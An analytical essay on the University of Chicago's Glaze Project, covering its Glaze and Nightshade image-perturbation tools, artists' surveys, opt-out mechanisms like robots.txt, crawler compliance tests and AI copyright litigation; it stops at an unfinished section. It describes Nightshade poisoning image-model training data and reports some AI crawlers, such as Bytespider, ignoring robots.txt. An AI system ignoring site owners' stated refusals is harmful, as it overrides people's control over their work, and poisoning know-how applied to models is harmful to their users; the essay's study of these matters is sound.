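# The Glaze Project's case for artists' technical self-defense against generative AI

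## What the Glaze Project is and how it came to work with artists

The Glaze Project is a research effort at the University of Chicago that makes free software for artists who don't want others to train AI on their pictures. Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng, both computer science professors, lead it from their SAND Lab (Security, Algorithms, Networking and Data). Its two main tools add a perturbation to an image, a small computed change that people barely notice but that alters how an AI model processes it. Glaze, released in March 2023, makes models detect the wrong style in an artwork. Nightshade, released in early 2024, makes models that train on an image learn to misidentify what it shows. The project also argues publicly that artists are justified in using these tools because they have no other dependable way to keep their work from being exploited.

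### How a model picks up an artist's style

A generative image model is an AI system that produces pictures from text prompts. Developers train it on a very large number of captioned images, typically scraped from the web by a crawler, a program that automatically visits pages and copies their content. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the tool, describes the training roughly as follows. A feature extractor turns each image x into a list of numbers, Φ(x), that captures its objects, layout, color and style. A second component turns the caption s into another list, G(s), and training adjusts this component until G(s) is close to Φ(x). When someone later types a prompt, the model computes the numbers for that text, and a decoder turns them into a new picture.

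The captions tie an artist's name to a style. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, was trained on LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion image links and captions. The people who compile such datasets usually discard images whose captions are very short or don't fit, but they do not filter out copyrighted work. LAION, the group behind the list, says that it only indexes links and stores no images, according to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025). If the data includes enough of an artist's pictures captioned with the artist's name, typing that name into a prompt may be all it takes to get an imitation.

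This happened to Kelly McKernan, a professional painter whose story opens the conference slides in which Shan and colleagues presented Glaze. McKernan spent years developing a style before going full time, living on commissions and online print sales and posting sample work online. LAION-5B came to include more than 50 of McKernan's paintings, without permission, payment or credit. People then began putting McKernan's name into prompts, including one for a watercolor portrait with flowing hair and vibrant colors "in the style of Kelly McKernan". The slides show the taking and the imitation but give no figure for lost income, so they are better evidence of how a painter could lose commissions than of how much McKernan lost.

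Prompting a model with an artist's name tends to fail for artists with less work online. Someone can instead mimic their style by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. The person downloads as few as 20 pictures by one artist, captions them, adds the artist's name to each caption and trains the model on them. Shan and colleagues timed this at about 18 minutes on a low-end consumer graphics card. The resulting mimicry can be very close. In the first well-known incident, a Reddit user fine-tuned a model on the work of the American illustrator Hollie Mengert and gave the model away. Online marketplaces for such models soon followed. Fine-tuning complicates consent because the person copying may be a hobbyist at home. Removing all of Mengert's pictures from an AI company's training data would not have stopped that Reddit user.

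### From a face cloak to Glaze

Before SAND Lab worked on art, it built Fawkes, a tool that alters photographs of people so that facial recognition systems cannot learn to identify them. Kim Van Deun, a Belgian fantasy illustrator, found Fawkes while looking for a way to protect photos of herself. In 2022 she emailed the lab to ask whether Fawkes would work on her drawings.

Fawkes would not protect artworks from image generators because it was designed to disrupt face recognition. A face recognition model only has to tell people apart, so its features mostly encode identity, and a small change to a photo can shift them a long way. An image generator's features must hold enough information to rebuild the whole picture, so shifting them as far takes a much more visible change. When Shan and colleagues later tested Fawkes on artworks, it performed poorly even when the changes were highly visible.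 Glaze gets around this problem by concentrating its changes on style.

Van Deun also told the lab about an online town hall that the Concept Art Association, an artists' advocacy group, was about to hold. Chicago magazine places the email around June 2022, while the Glaze paper dates the artists' first approach to September. The town hall seems to have taken place in November. Zhao happened to be free that day and joined. The host was Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who later became lead plaintiff in a class action against several image-generator companies. The fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski described at the event how he had searched for his own name and found AI-made copies in place of his paintings.

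When the organizers opened the floor, Zhao was first in line. He suggested a tool that would turn art into digital junk once someone scraped it, or, more cooperatively, a way to track how much of an artist's work had gone into a model so that the artist could claim a share of the profit. Ortiz suggested that if someone typed her name into a prompt, "bananas would come out". The lab chose sabotage, though it could have pursued royalties. That choice is relevant to the survey below, in which many artists objected less to AI art itself than to the lack of permission and pay.

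Shawn Shan, then a doctoral student in the lab, coded the algorithm. Ortiz provided her entire catalog for testing, and four working artists supplied between 26 and 34 private pieces each for the experiments. Artists also told the researchers what kinds of alteration they would accept, passed the survey on to colleagues in the Concept Art Association and the Animation Guild, and later helped design the interface. The slides by Shan and colleagues list more than a dozen collaborators, including Van Deun, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and the photographer Jingna Zhang. "A lot of people were in pain," Zhao said in *Artists use technology vs. AI copycats* (2023), and the team worked fast, finishing in about four months.

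The beta appeared in March 2023, and Ortiz released *Musa Victoriosa*, the first painting published with Glaze's protection. Version 1.0 followed in June, Thacker (2023) reported in *Glaze protects artists' images from 'unethical AI models'*. Many artists turned out to use phones, tablets or old machines, not the desktop computers with decent graphics cards that the researchers had assumed. In August 2023 the team therefore added WebGlaze, which does the computing on a server. The lab released Nightshade early the next year, after concluding that protecting artists one at a time would not address scraping itself.

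Artists had downloaded Glaze more than 740,000 times by June 2023. By March 2025 the count was over 5 million for Glaze and over 2 million for Nightshade, and by that June the two together had reached almost nine million, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025). UChicago News' *Is that song AI-generated?* (2026) gives the latest figure, over 13 million downloads in more than 160 countries. These totals don't show how many artists use the tools, because someone who installs every new version (Glaze is now at 2.2) may be counted several times. They also don't show how many pictures online carry the changes.

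### Who pays, and who gets in

The project's tools are free to artists. Zhao writes on the Glaze Project website that the team is "not interested in profit" and that there is no business model, subscription, hidden fee or startup. The Glaze paper credits grants from the US National Science Foundation and a program of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The desktop version of Glaze runs without a network connection, so pictures never leave the artist's computer. It contacts the project's servers only to check for updates. The team keeps the code closed to make attacks harder.

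WebGlaze is a partial exception to the offline principle because artists have to upload their images. According to the Glaze Project's *WebGlaze* page, a graphics server in the basement of the lab's building processes each image, emails back the result and immediately deletes both versions. (The service ran on Amazon's cloud until the team's free credits expired.) Artists must trust the team to delete the images. They also need an invitation, which the team gives only to human artists who do not use generative AI. Zhao hands out some invitations in person, and the Glaze Project announced on its Bluesky account that he planned to bring about 500 to a panel at the Lightbox Expo art convention in October 2025.

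The page's explanation for the rule is that AI artists "do not need Glaze anyway". This seems too hasty. An illustrator who uses an image generator for rough drafts but paints the finished piece by hand has a style that someone could copy, and Shan and colleagues themselves found that some working artists see AI as a new avenue for their art. The team may ration its limited server time as it likes, but the rule also reflects a view about who belongs to the community worth protecting. The rule does not apply to the desktop program, which anyone can download.

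Zhao and Zheng have since set up an organization outside the lab for the wider effort. The project announced it on December 25, 2025 as ETCH, short for Ethical Technology and Computing for Humanity, and it is now a public charity under US tax law. According to the University of Chicago's *Unmasking AI Music*, ETCH funds and supports research on ethical technology, works with creative communities and turns technical findings into practical guidance. Its board members and advisers come from the university's computer science department and its law, medical and business schools. Its first product, in April 2026, was Quicksilver, a browser extension that checks a song's audio for traces of two popular AI music generators.

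ETCH changes the project's finances somewhat. Zhao, its president, told Lovelace (2026), in *Creators' hero unveils ethical tech venture in fight to preserve human creativity*, that the tools will always be free for individual creatives but that he is interested in licensing revenue from companies, several of which had already been in touch. This is consistent with the original stance, since a charity can earn licensing revenue without anyone profiting. Still, "no business model" no longer fully describes the project, and a charity that depended on entertainment companies for income would have to consider whose interests it was serving when the companies' interests differed from the artists'.

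### What artists reported about harm

The project's best evidence on harm is a January 2023 survey with 1,207 responses, 1,156 of them from artists. Respondents described what they knew and feared about AI art, then rated imitations and altered artworks. About half of the artists worked part time or freelance, and 62% had been working as artists for five years or less. A few professional artists circulated the survey through their groups, only weeks after a mass protest against AI images on the portfolio site ArtStation, so the sample was probably more worried and better informed about AI art than artists in general.

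Shan and colleagues report that 97% of the artists surveyed expected AI mimicry to reduce some artists' job security, 88% thought it would discourage new students from studying art, and 70% thought it would diminish creativity. When asked about themselves rather than others, 24% believed that AI art had already affected their own job security, and another 53% expected it to within three years. The 24% figure comes closest to measuring actual harm, but it is self-reported and not backed by earnings data. It is also nearly four years old, and the models have improved a great deal since.

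Over 95% of the artists surveyed posted their work online. Of those, 53% had cut back or expected to, and 55% of that group thought doing so would significantly hurt their careers. This last group makes up roughly 28% of the whole sample. Artists find customers online, so fear of scraping is enough to cause this loss, even if nobody buys an AI imitation instead of a commission.

The researchers also showed participants originals by 23 artists next to a model's imitations. Of the participating artists, 77% rated the mimicry successful or very successful, and a further 19% somewhat successful. The researchers were surprised by how much of the anger concerned scraping without permission or compensation. One participant said they would have "no problem" with the technology if companies asked artists, paid them and charged users.

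The researchers then asked artists how much alteration they would accept in return for protection. Each artist saw three random pairs of original and Glazed artworks and said whether they would post the altered version on their own website. A budget, p, limits how much the two versions may differ on a standard measure of perceived image distortion. At p = 0.05, the setting the researchers adopted, more than 92% were willing or very willing to post the altered version. Lowering p to 0.03 raised that share only to 94.3%. At p = 0.2, where the changes are clearly visible, 32.8% were still willing.

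In the University of Chicago's *UChicago Scientists Develop New Tool to Protect Artists from AI Mimicry*, Shan attributed this tolerance to the "devastating consequences" artists foresee if someone steals their style. That explanation is plausible, since more than 80% had already used cruder defenses such as watermarks or low-resolution uploads. But about two thirds would not accept visible damage to their pictures, even in a sample this alarmed. The average may also be too favorable for some kinds of art, because Glaze's changes show up more on flat colors and smooth backgrounds, which would matter more to a cartoonist than to an oil painter.

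### Is AI emptying the art schools?

Zhao often claims that AI is "destroying the pipeline" of future artists on whom AI itself depends. The Glaze Project website mentions "plummeting student enrollment", and Chicago magazine says flatly that art schools are closing.

The evidence for this is thin. The website bases its claim of falling enrollment on conversations with art school administrators and teachers, and neither it nor the magazine gives enrollment numbers or names a college that blamed AI for its troubles. The survey's 88% figure reflects only what artists thought students would do. Small colleges can also lose students because of high tuition or a shrinking number of school leavers. Attributing a decline to AI would require showing that applications to art programs fell faster after 2022 than before, and faster than applications to comparable subjects. Until someone shows that,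 the claim is best treated as a worry voiced by people close to art education.

The case that image generators have hurt entry-level workers is a bit stronger, though anecdotal. Jordan Hetzer, an art director in New York, told the magazine that he now uses Midjourney for drafts that a junior designer would have produced five years earlier. But Hetzer is not copying anybody's style, and a model trained entirely on licensed pictures could replace the junior designer in the same way. Requiring consent would therefore address the complaint about scraping and much of the complaint about mimicry, but leave this kind of displacement mostly unaffected.

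### The argument in steps

The project's case is spread over papers, web pages and interviews. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows.

1. **Training on artists' work without their consent harms them.** It uses their labor without pay or credit, lets others imitate their styles and pushes them to stop showing their work. The evidence that artists perceive these harms is good. The evidence on how much income they have lost is weak.
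2. **Opt-outs do not secure consent.** An opt-out is an arrangement under which work may be used for training unless its owner objects, so silence counts as a yes. The Glaze paper does concede that established artists, whose older pictures are already in circulation, have to rely on opt-out and removal options for that work.
3. **The law is too weak or too slow.** Lawsuits and regulation can take years and are hard to enforce across borders. The project's fear is that they will arrive after the profession has already collapsed.
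4. **Technical tools can protect artists or make scraping costly.** Glaze is meant to do the first and Nightshade the second. The project presents Glaze as a stopgap until legal protection takes hold, so it doesn't have to work forever, but it does have to work for long enough to matter.
5. **Artists are therefore justified in using these tools.** For Glaze this is a fairly modest conclusion, since an artist who alters a picture before posting it mainly frustrates people trying to copy that artist. Nightshade needs a further assumption, that it is fair to degrade a model which many other people use because its developer trained on pictures without asking.

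## Whether opt-out lists and robots.txt give artists a real choice

Zhao and Zheng use "consent" to mean permission before use. On the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains (2024), Zheng said that companies wanting to train on copyrighted work should get consent and then buy the data. An opt-out instead requires the artist to act, so an artist who has never heard of it counts as having agreed.

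On the same program, Zhao called opt-out lists a "mirage of consent". He said companies do not have to respect their own opt-outs, and artists could not prove a violation because nobody can show technically that a particular work went into a model. Smaller companies out of the public eye, he said, need not offer an opt-out at all, since they can scrape without anyone knowing. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the project's second tool, similarly describes opt-out lists and do-not-crawl instructions as "not enforceable or verifiable" and easy for any trainer to ignore. The Nightshade team added, in a statement quoted by MediaNama (2024), that trainers had disregarded such lists in the past.

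AI developers can ignore robots.txt, the text file that lists which crawlers may copy which pages of a website, because the file can't block a crawler. Measurement is needed to show whether they do ignore opt-outs. Opt-outs could also fail because artists don't know about them or can't use them, and they are worth less if nobody can check whether a company complied.

Much of the evidence on these points comes from *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025). Two of its six authors, Zhao and Shan, also built Glaze, and Ortiz helped with the survey. Its results that suggest opt-outs work carry extra weight, because one might expect this team to find that they fail.

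### What artists know and control

The researchers surveyed 203 artists who post their work online. They recruited through artists' social circles and professional networks, such as Discord channels, and asked participants to pass the survey on. Most participants (87%) made money from their art, though only two thirds considered themselves professionals. Of all participants, 83% had already taken some action in response to AI art, and 71% of those used Glaze, or about 59% of the sample. The participants had probably thought more about scraping than most artists have.

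Even so, 59% of the participants had never heard of robots.txt. Participants rated their understanding of it at an average of 1.99 on a scale of 1 to 5, not far above the 1.56 they gave "nearest diffusion tree", apparently a made-up term included as a check. Awareness among artists in general may well be lower.

More than 97% of respondents wanted a way to block AI crawlers. Once the survey had explained robots.txt, 75% of those new to it said they would be likely or very likely to adopt it. That figure should be discounted somewhat because the explanation, which the researchers wrote with ChatGPT's help, called robots.txt a "simple tool" and a "quick win". But the explanation also warned that some companies ignore the file, and 77% of this group doubted that AI companies would respect it.

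Artists who know about robots.txt often can't use it. Of 38 participants who had a personal website and already knew about the file, 27 had not used it against AI crawlers, most often because they didn't know how. Nine said they had no control over its contents.

Liu and colleagues then examined 1,182 artists' websites, found through the member directories of two US artists' associations. Most used commercial hosting services, few of which let customers change robots.txt. The paid version of Wix lets customers edit the file however they like, but none of its customers in the sample had done so. Squarespace offers a switch that adds ten AI-related crawlers to the file's list of disallowed crawlers. Only 49 of the 293 artists on Squarespace, or 17%, had turned it on.

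Ignorance may not explain the whole gap between 75% and 17%. The two figures come from different groups, people often don't do what they say they will, and some artists may also have worried about becoming harder to find online. Don't Steal This Blog's *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* gives a similar comparison from music. Only 10% of members opted out when the music library AudioSparx made a training deal with Stability AI, while polls find that over 90% of musicians and visual artists in some countries want rights holders to be paid. That comparison is even looser, since someone who wants payment may be content with a deal. Still, a company can't reasonably treat silence as agreement when so few people have used an opt-out that many have never noticed.

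Some hosts protect artists who take no action themselves, though the host decides whether to do so. Carbonmade's default robots.txt disallows two AI crawlers on every customer's site. ArtStation does not let artists edit robots.txt, but it presents all automated visitors with captcha-like challenges, and under its terms it does not license users' work for generative AI training. Counting robots.txt files alone therefore overstates how exposed artists on ArtStation were.

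### Which crawlers obeyed

To test whether crawlers obey robots.txt, the researchers built two websites. One barred all crawlers, and the other barred AI crawlers by name. The researchers logged visits from September 2024 to March 2025, and nine AI crawlers came unprompted. In November 2024 they also asked AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Meta's assistant and apps in ChatGPT's store, to fetch pages from the sites. The store apps relied on 23 crawlers run by outside companies.

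| Crawler | Operator | Response to robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Obeyed |
| Applebot | Apple | Obeyed |
| CCBot | Common Crawl | Obeyed |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Obeyed |
| GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot | OpenAI | Obeyed |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | Meta | Obeyed |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Obeyed when the researchers triggered it, but made one unprompted visit without reading the file |
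| Bytespider | ByteDance | Read the file and ignored it |
| 23 crawlers behind ChatGPT store apps | Various | One obeyed, 20 never requested the file, and two requested it wrongly or only occasionally |

These results do not show that AI trainers in general ignore opt-outs. Among the crawlers that collect training data, only ByteDance's clearly disobeyed. Most of the other violations came from small assistant apps that fetch a page when a user asks for it, which is different from training on it. The project is right that compliance is voluntary and that some operators don't comply, but "ignored" is the wrong word for how the largest American companies' crawlers treated opt-outs in 2024 and early 2025.

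Many of the 24 crawler names on the researchers' list never appeared at the test sites. None of the 24 belongs to Midjourney or Stability AI, whose image generators provoked much of the artists' anger, so the tests don't show how those two companies behave. The researchers also caution that crawlers' behavior may change.

Robots.txt keeps out a crawler that obeys it only if the file names that crawler. Squarespace's file listed ten names, including two older Anthropic labels, but omitted ClaudeBot and Meta-ExternalAgent. Both of those crawlers visited the test sites and obeyed robots.txt there, so they would probably have stayed away from Squarespace portfolios if the file had listed them. Squarespace nevertheless told customers that with the switch on, "your site won't be scanned to train AI models".

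Large publishers have benefited more from robots.txt. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 popular websites dropped their restrictions on OpenAI's GPTBot, and many of them belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with the company. These publishers seem to have refused access, negotiated, and then granted it for a price. That is close to what Zheng means by consent, and it suggests that a refusal in robots.txt can have some value. Unlike a publisher with dozens of websites, though, a freelance illustrator almost certainly can't get OpenAI to negotiate.

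### Blocking crawlers at the network

A website can also refuse to send its pages to a crawler. Many do this through a reverse proxy, a service that sits between a site and its visitors and filters requests. Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular websites, first posing as an ordinary browser and then as two Anthropic crawlers, and found that at least 14% blocked the crawlers.

They also put their own site behind Cloudflare, a large proxy provider, and sent it requests under hundreds of crawler names, first with Cloudflare's "Block AI Bots" setting off and then with it on. The setting blocked 17 crawlers, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Bytespider. This protects a site better than robots.txt because it can stop crawlers that ignore robots.txt. But it works only if the proxy recognizes the crawler, and catching one that poses as an ordinary browser takes more advanced detection.

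The setting also could not stop training by Google or Meta. Google uses the same crawler for search and AI, so a site that blocks it risks disappearing from search results. To stay in the results and decline training, the owner has to list a special name, Google-Extended, in robots.txt, which is again only a request.

In October 2024, only 5.7% of the popular Cloudflare sites that the researchers could classify had the setting on. That figure is two years old and doesn't cover artists' portfolios. An artist on a hosting service would usually need the host to do the blocking. Zhao said in Marketplace's *The “poison pill” that protects artists’ work from AI scraping* (2024) that the best creators could do was sign an opt-out list and "hope that the AI trainers are kind enough to respect it". This was roughly right for artists who post on other people's sites, but too pessimistic for anyone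 who runs their own.

### Copies the artist does not control

Few artists can avoid posting on other people's sites. Danny Lin, a storyboard artist and president of the Animation Guild, told California legislators in December 2025 that animation jobs often last only months and that sharing work online is "nearly unavoidable" for finding the next one (CalMatters transcript, *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary*, 2025).

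An artist's robots.txt file doesn't cover copies of a picture on other sites. As Rasin (2025) points out, an artist can opt out on a personal website and still have their work end up in a training set through Instagram. The same happens when a fan reposts the picture, even if every crawler obeys every robots.txt file it reads. Tech Policy Press argues that creators therefore need signals of their own, and describes a proposal by the social network Bluesky to let each user say whether AI developers may scrape their posts.

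Artists who opt out today can also hope to influence only future models, and probably not those already trained. OpenAI announced GPTBot's name only in August 2023, by which time LAION-5B already listed McKernan's paintings. Zhao told the California hearing that "machine unlearning", the attempt to remove something from a trained model, is largely unreliable because models entangle what they learn from different works.

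Spawning, the company behind the search site Have I Been Trained, built a registry where artists can look up their pictures in the data used to train Stable Diffusion and mark the ones they want left out of future training. Stability AI said it would honor these requests, and the registry covered more than 80 million artworks within months, according to AI as Normal Technology's *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It's not enough*. The article objects that this puts the burden on artists, who have to find and mark their own work.

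Spawning defends opt-outs in *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping*, arguing that they fail when they are attached to a website rather than to the image itself. An image dataset is a list of links. If a crawler finds an artist's picture through a second website that links to it, the crawler checks that site's permissions and not the artist's. Rereading robots.txt for each of a billion links before every round of training would also be slow and expensive. Spawning therefore attaches the opt-out to the image's own web address, from which the image is downloaded.

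That handles relinking well and helps developers who want to comply. It helps less with reposting, because a picture that someone saves and uploads elsewhere gets a new address. Matching the picture itself would address this better, for example with the fuzzy fingerprints that Zhao has proposed for searching training data. The registry also binds only developers who agree to consult it. Pasquale and Sun (2024), two law professors who share the artists' complaint about nonconsensual use, propose a streamlined opt-out that AI providers would have to honor. This would meet Zhao's objection that companies can ignore opt-outs, but artists who did not opt out would still be treated as consenting.

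### Can anyone tell whether a company complied?

Liu and colleagues ran the servers and kept the logs, so they could measure whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt. An artist with a portfolio on a hosting service will rarely have comparable records, and even good logs don't reveal a crawler that hides its identity. Logs also can't show whether Google honors a Google-Extended opt-out, because Google's crawler copies the page either way. The owner has to trust that Google keeps the copy out of training.

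Artists can instead look for traces in the finished model. If a model reproduces a distinctive painting almost exactly, the painter has good evidence that it trained on some copy of that painting, so Zhao's view that proof is technically impossible is too strong. But a model can learn from a picture without ever reproducing it recognizably, and a convincing imitation of a style may derive from the artist's other pictures or from other people's imitations. In most cases, examining the model alone probably won't show whether it trained on a particular picture.

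Even proof that a company trained on a picture would not show that it violated an opt-out, because it may have collected the picture before the artist objected or from a repost that no opt-out covered. The artist would need to know which copy the company took and when, and usually only the company knows this. Zhao's practical conclusion is therefore better supported than his technical claim. Public datasets such as LAION-5B are an exception to this lack of information because anyone can search them, which is also why the project favors making developers disclose what they trained on.

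### The European rule

In the European Union, respecting an opt-out is a legal duty. Gerard de Graaf, who represents the EU in San Francisco, explained the system at the same California hearing. A 2019 copyright directive permits text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. Copyright owners can opt out of commercial mining, in which case a developer needs a license, but they cannot opt out of mining for scientific research. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law, and an accompanying code of practice commits them to following robots.txt and other current protocols.

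Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). The Nightshade team's remark that trainers could ignore opt-outs with "zero consequences" is out of date for companies that offer such models in Europe, though it still applies to small scrapers that regulators haven't noticed. Artists who want to enforce the right themselves may have to go to court, which de Graaf called slow and expensive.

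De Graaf presented the European system as requiring developers to get authorization unless a narrow exception applies. For commercial training, though, the exception is broad because it covers every work whose owner has not objected. In the project's terms, this is still an opt-out, but one backed by penalties.

De Graaf acknowledged that rights holders do not always know they can opt out, that those who know often aren't sure how, and that some have found that opting out of training also removed them from search engines. He regarded these as problems of implementation and said the EU was studying a central repository of opt-outs, which could greatly reduce the confusion about how to object. But Liu and colleagues found much the same faults, and only about a quarter of the artists they surveyed lived in Europe. This suggests that making an opt-out binding does little for people who have never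 heard of it.

Requiring permission first would solve that problem but create others. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told the hearing that training data now includes more than ten billion works, and that demanding each owner's consent would mean either no training sets or models that learn from a "weird and skewed subset of the world". This is a serious objection to asking every owner individually, but a weaker one to licensing work in bulk, which Lemley himself considers feasible for music and news. However, bulk licensing would suit companies that already own large catalogs, and an illustrator would have to join a collective body to benefit.

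## Whether the law gives artists leverage over AI training

American copyright law has no equivalent of the European opt-out. An artist who objects to AI training has to persuade a court that the training infringed copyright. The developer will usually argue fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

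The Glaze Project accepts that artists may have rights, and Zhao and Zheng have both said they hope the law will eventually make their tools unnecessary. The project's premise is that artists usually can't see what a company trained on, can't afford a long lawsuit, and may lose their livelihoods before a court rules. That premise could hold even if artists won in court, if the victory came late enough. It would be much weaker if artists could already use the law to bargain.

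### The artists' own lawsuit

Ortiz, McKernan and the cartoonist Sarah Andersen sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art-sharing site DeviantArt in January 2023. According to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*, they alleged that the companies infringed their copyrights by training on their work without permission and generating images "in the style" of the artists. They also claimed unfair competition, breach of contract and violations of their right of publicity, which covers commercial use of a person's name or likeness. In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the case but let the artists revise their complaint.

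In August 2024 Orrick allowed the revised complaint's claims of direct copyright infringement to proceed on two theories. One is that the AI model is an infringing copy because it contains the artists' works in transformed form. The other is that distributing the model amounts to distributing those works. Orrick found both plausible, but at that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true. Whether the models actually contain the works in some form is a question for summary judgment, when the judge looks at the evidence and decides whether a trial is needed.

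If a model is an infringing copy of the art it was trained on, artists could have a claim against anyone who distributes it, which would matter a great deal for an open model such as Stable Diffusion. Stability AI denies that its models store their training data.

Orrick had scheduled the trial for September 2026. Early that year he moved the summary judgment hearing from November 2026 to February 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that tracks AI copyright suits. In September he moved it again, to September 29, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). The hearing will also cover whether the plaintiffs may represent other artists as a class. As of December 2026, the artists have neither a fair-use ruling nor a certified class, and the hearing is set for more than four and a half years after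 they sued. The *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026) names eight plaintiffs, including Ortiz but no longer McKernan.

Andersen shows that an AI copyright case can take a long time, but it is weaker evidence that such cases must. The artists themselves asked for both of these postponements, and the case has moved slowly compared with other AI copyright suits. Book authors who sued later already had rulings in 2025.

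Artists who wait for someone else's case to be decided also risk missing the deadline to sue, which is generally three years for US copyright owners. EVOX Productions sued several companies over about 104,000 car photographs, and in October 2026 Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt asked the court to dismiss EVOX's claims, arguing in part that it had sued too late, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). Courts usually pause the deadline for members of a proposed class, so Andersen may protect some artists who have done nothing, but artists outside the class could run out of time.

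### What the fair-use rulings changed

As of June 2026, California legislative staff knew of only three trial-court rulings on whether AI training is fair use, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412* (2026). None concerned images, and none binds Judge Orrick.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training a language model on books was fair use but that downloading pirated copies of them was not. Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites, agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, or roughly $3,000 per covered book. In May 2026 the judge was still asking for more argument on its terms. The settlement offers artists limited encouragement because Anthropic was liable for how it obtained the books, not for training on them, and most illustrators' complaint is that companies copied pictures the illustrators had posted publicly themselves.

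*Kadrey v. Meta* may help artists more, even though Meta won. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the authors had presented no meaningful evidence that Meta's model would flood the market with competing works, but added that plaintiffs with better evidence of market harm would often win. An illustrator whose clients switch to AI imitations can argue more directly than most novelists that AI replaces their work. But the illustrator would have to prove it, and earnings data may be the evidence artists most need in court. The project's evidence of harm is weakest on this point. The survey behind the Glaze paper has no earnings data, so it wouldn't be enough.

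In the third ruling, the judge rejected the fair-use defense of Ross Intelligence, which had used summaries from Westlaw, a legal research service, to build a competing research tool. An appeals court heard the case in June 2026.

The question is still open, and companies are trying to influence one another's cases. In late October 2026, Midjourney and Runway, both defendants in Andersen, asked to file briefs supporting OpenAI's fair-use defense against authors and news publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026). Uncertainty can give rights holders leverage, since a company that might lose has a reason to settle. Several record labels settled with the AI music company Suno and agreed to work with it on commercial products. So far, though, this leverage has mostly gone to companies that own large catalogs.

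### Who gets to see the training data

Ortiz described the artists' side to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. According to the US Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024), she said she had found almost all her work in AI training data and that people had used her name in prompts thousands of times. She accused companies of "data laundering", by which she meant having a third party collect data in the name of research and then using it commercially. She asked Congress to require "3Cs and a T": consent, credit, compensation and transparency.

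At the same hearing, Ben Brooks of Stability AI pointed out that anyone could search the dataset from which the company had selected two billion images to train Stable Diffusion. The claim that artists cannot see what a company trained on is therefore right about developers that keep their data private, but it was wrong about Stable Diffusion, the model that started the dispute. The early lawsuit against Stability AI gave those developers another reason to keep their data private.

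Plaintiffs can sometimes get access to an AI company's training data. Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. and other studios are suing Midjourney, and in September 2026 a magistrate judge approved an agreed procedure for sharing the data. Midjourney must copy all the images and videos it used to train versions 4 through 8 of its models into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). Getty Images says Stability AI copied more than 12 million of its photographs, and most of its claims survived a motion to dismiss in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026).

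An individual illustrator can't easily do the same. The California committee's staff wrote that suing is the only way to find out whether a developer used a specific work, and that for many artists a lawsuit is "simply out of the question". Class actions reduce this problem because the lawyers can take their fee from a settlement. The authors' lawyers in Bartz asked for $320 million. But lawyers have to expect to win before they take on a class action, and they have to judge that before they see the data.

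Copyright owners must also register a work with the US Copyright Office before they can sue, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025), a background paper by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and Senate Judiciary Committee for their joint hearing that December. Lemley told the hearing that many artists don't register each new piece. Some of them would have no case even if they could see all the training data.

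### How a fuzzy fingerprint works

Zhao argued in his testimony at the December 8, 2025 hearing that developers could, at little cost, tell artists what they had trained on. Storage companies already search enormous collections for duplicate files. They typically use a hash function, which turns a file into a short code that can't feasibly be turned back into the file. Identical files always produce the same code, but adding a single period to a file changes its code completely. Training data is full of small differences, such as scanning errors, so an ordinary hash would miss many copies. A fuzzy fingerprint avoids this problem by hashing small pieces of a work separately.

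1. **Slide a window over the text.** Take a stretch of fixed length, say the first 50 characters. Move along by one character, take the next 50, and continue to the end.
2. **Hash each piece.** A long book produces hundreds of thousands of codes.
3. **Keep a fixed selection.** A rule picks perhaps ten of the codes. One simple rule would be to keep the ten lowest numbers. The choice is effectively random, but the same text always gives the same ten.
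4. **Compare.** The developer fingerprints its training data in the same way and looks for overlaps. Zhao said that another copy of the work would almost certainly share at least five to seven of the ten codes.

A typo affects only the windows that contain it. In a book of 500,000 characters, one wrong letter changes 50 codes, or about one in 10,000, and will probably leave all ten selected codes unchanged. If a scanner misreads one character in every thousand, about 95% of the windows are unchanged and the match is still obvious. If it misreads one in fifty, only about 36% are unchanged, and the copy would probably share fewer than five codes with the original. Zhao's statement that a copy would "astronomically" rarely escape detection is therefore reasonable for nearly verbatim copies but too strong for rough ones, such as a bad automatic transcript of someone reading a book aloud. A shorter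 window would catch more rough copies but also produce more false matches.

Zhao said the method also works for images, though his example was the text of *Alice in Wonderland*. Resizing a picture changes nearly all its pixel values, so an image version would have to fingerprint features that survive resizing, which seems feasible. Another witness, Juliun Brabon, whose company Stability is unrelated to Stability AI, searched public training datasets for several pictures during the hearing and found exact or near-exact matches.

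### Checking the cost

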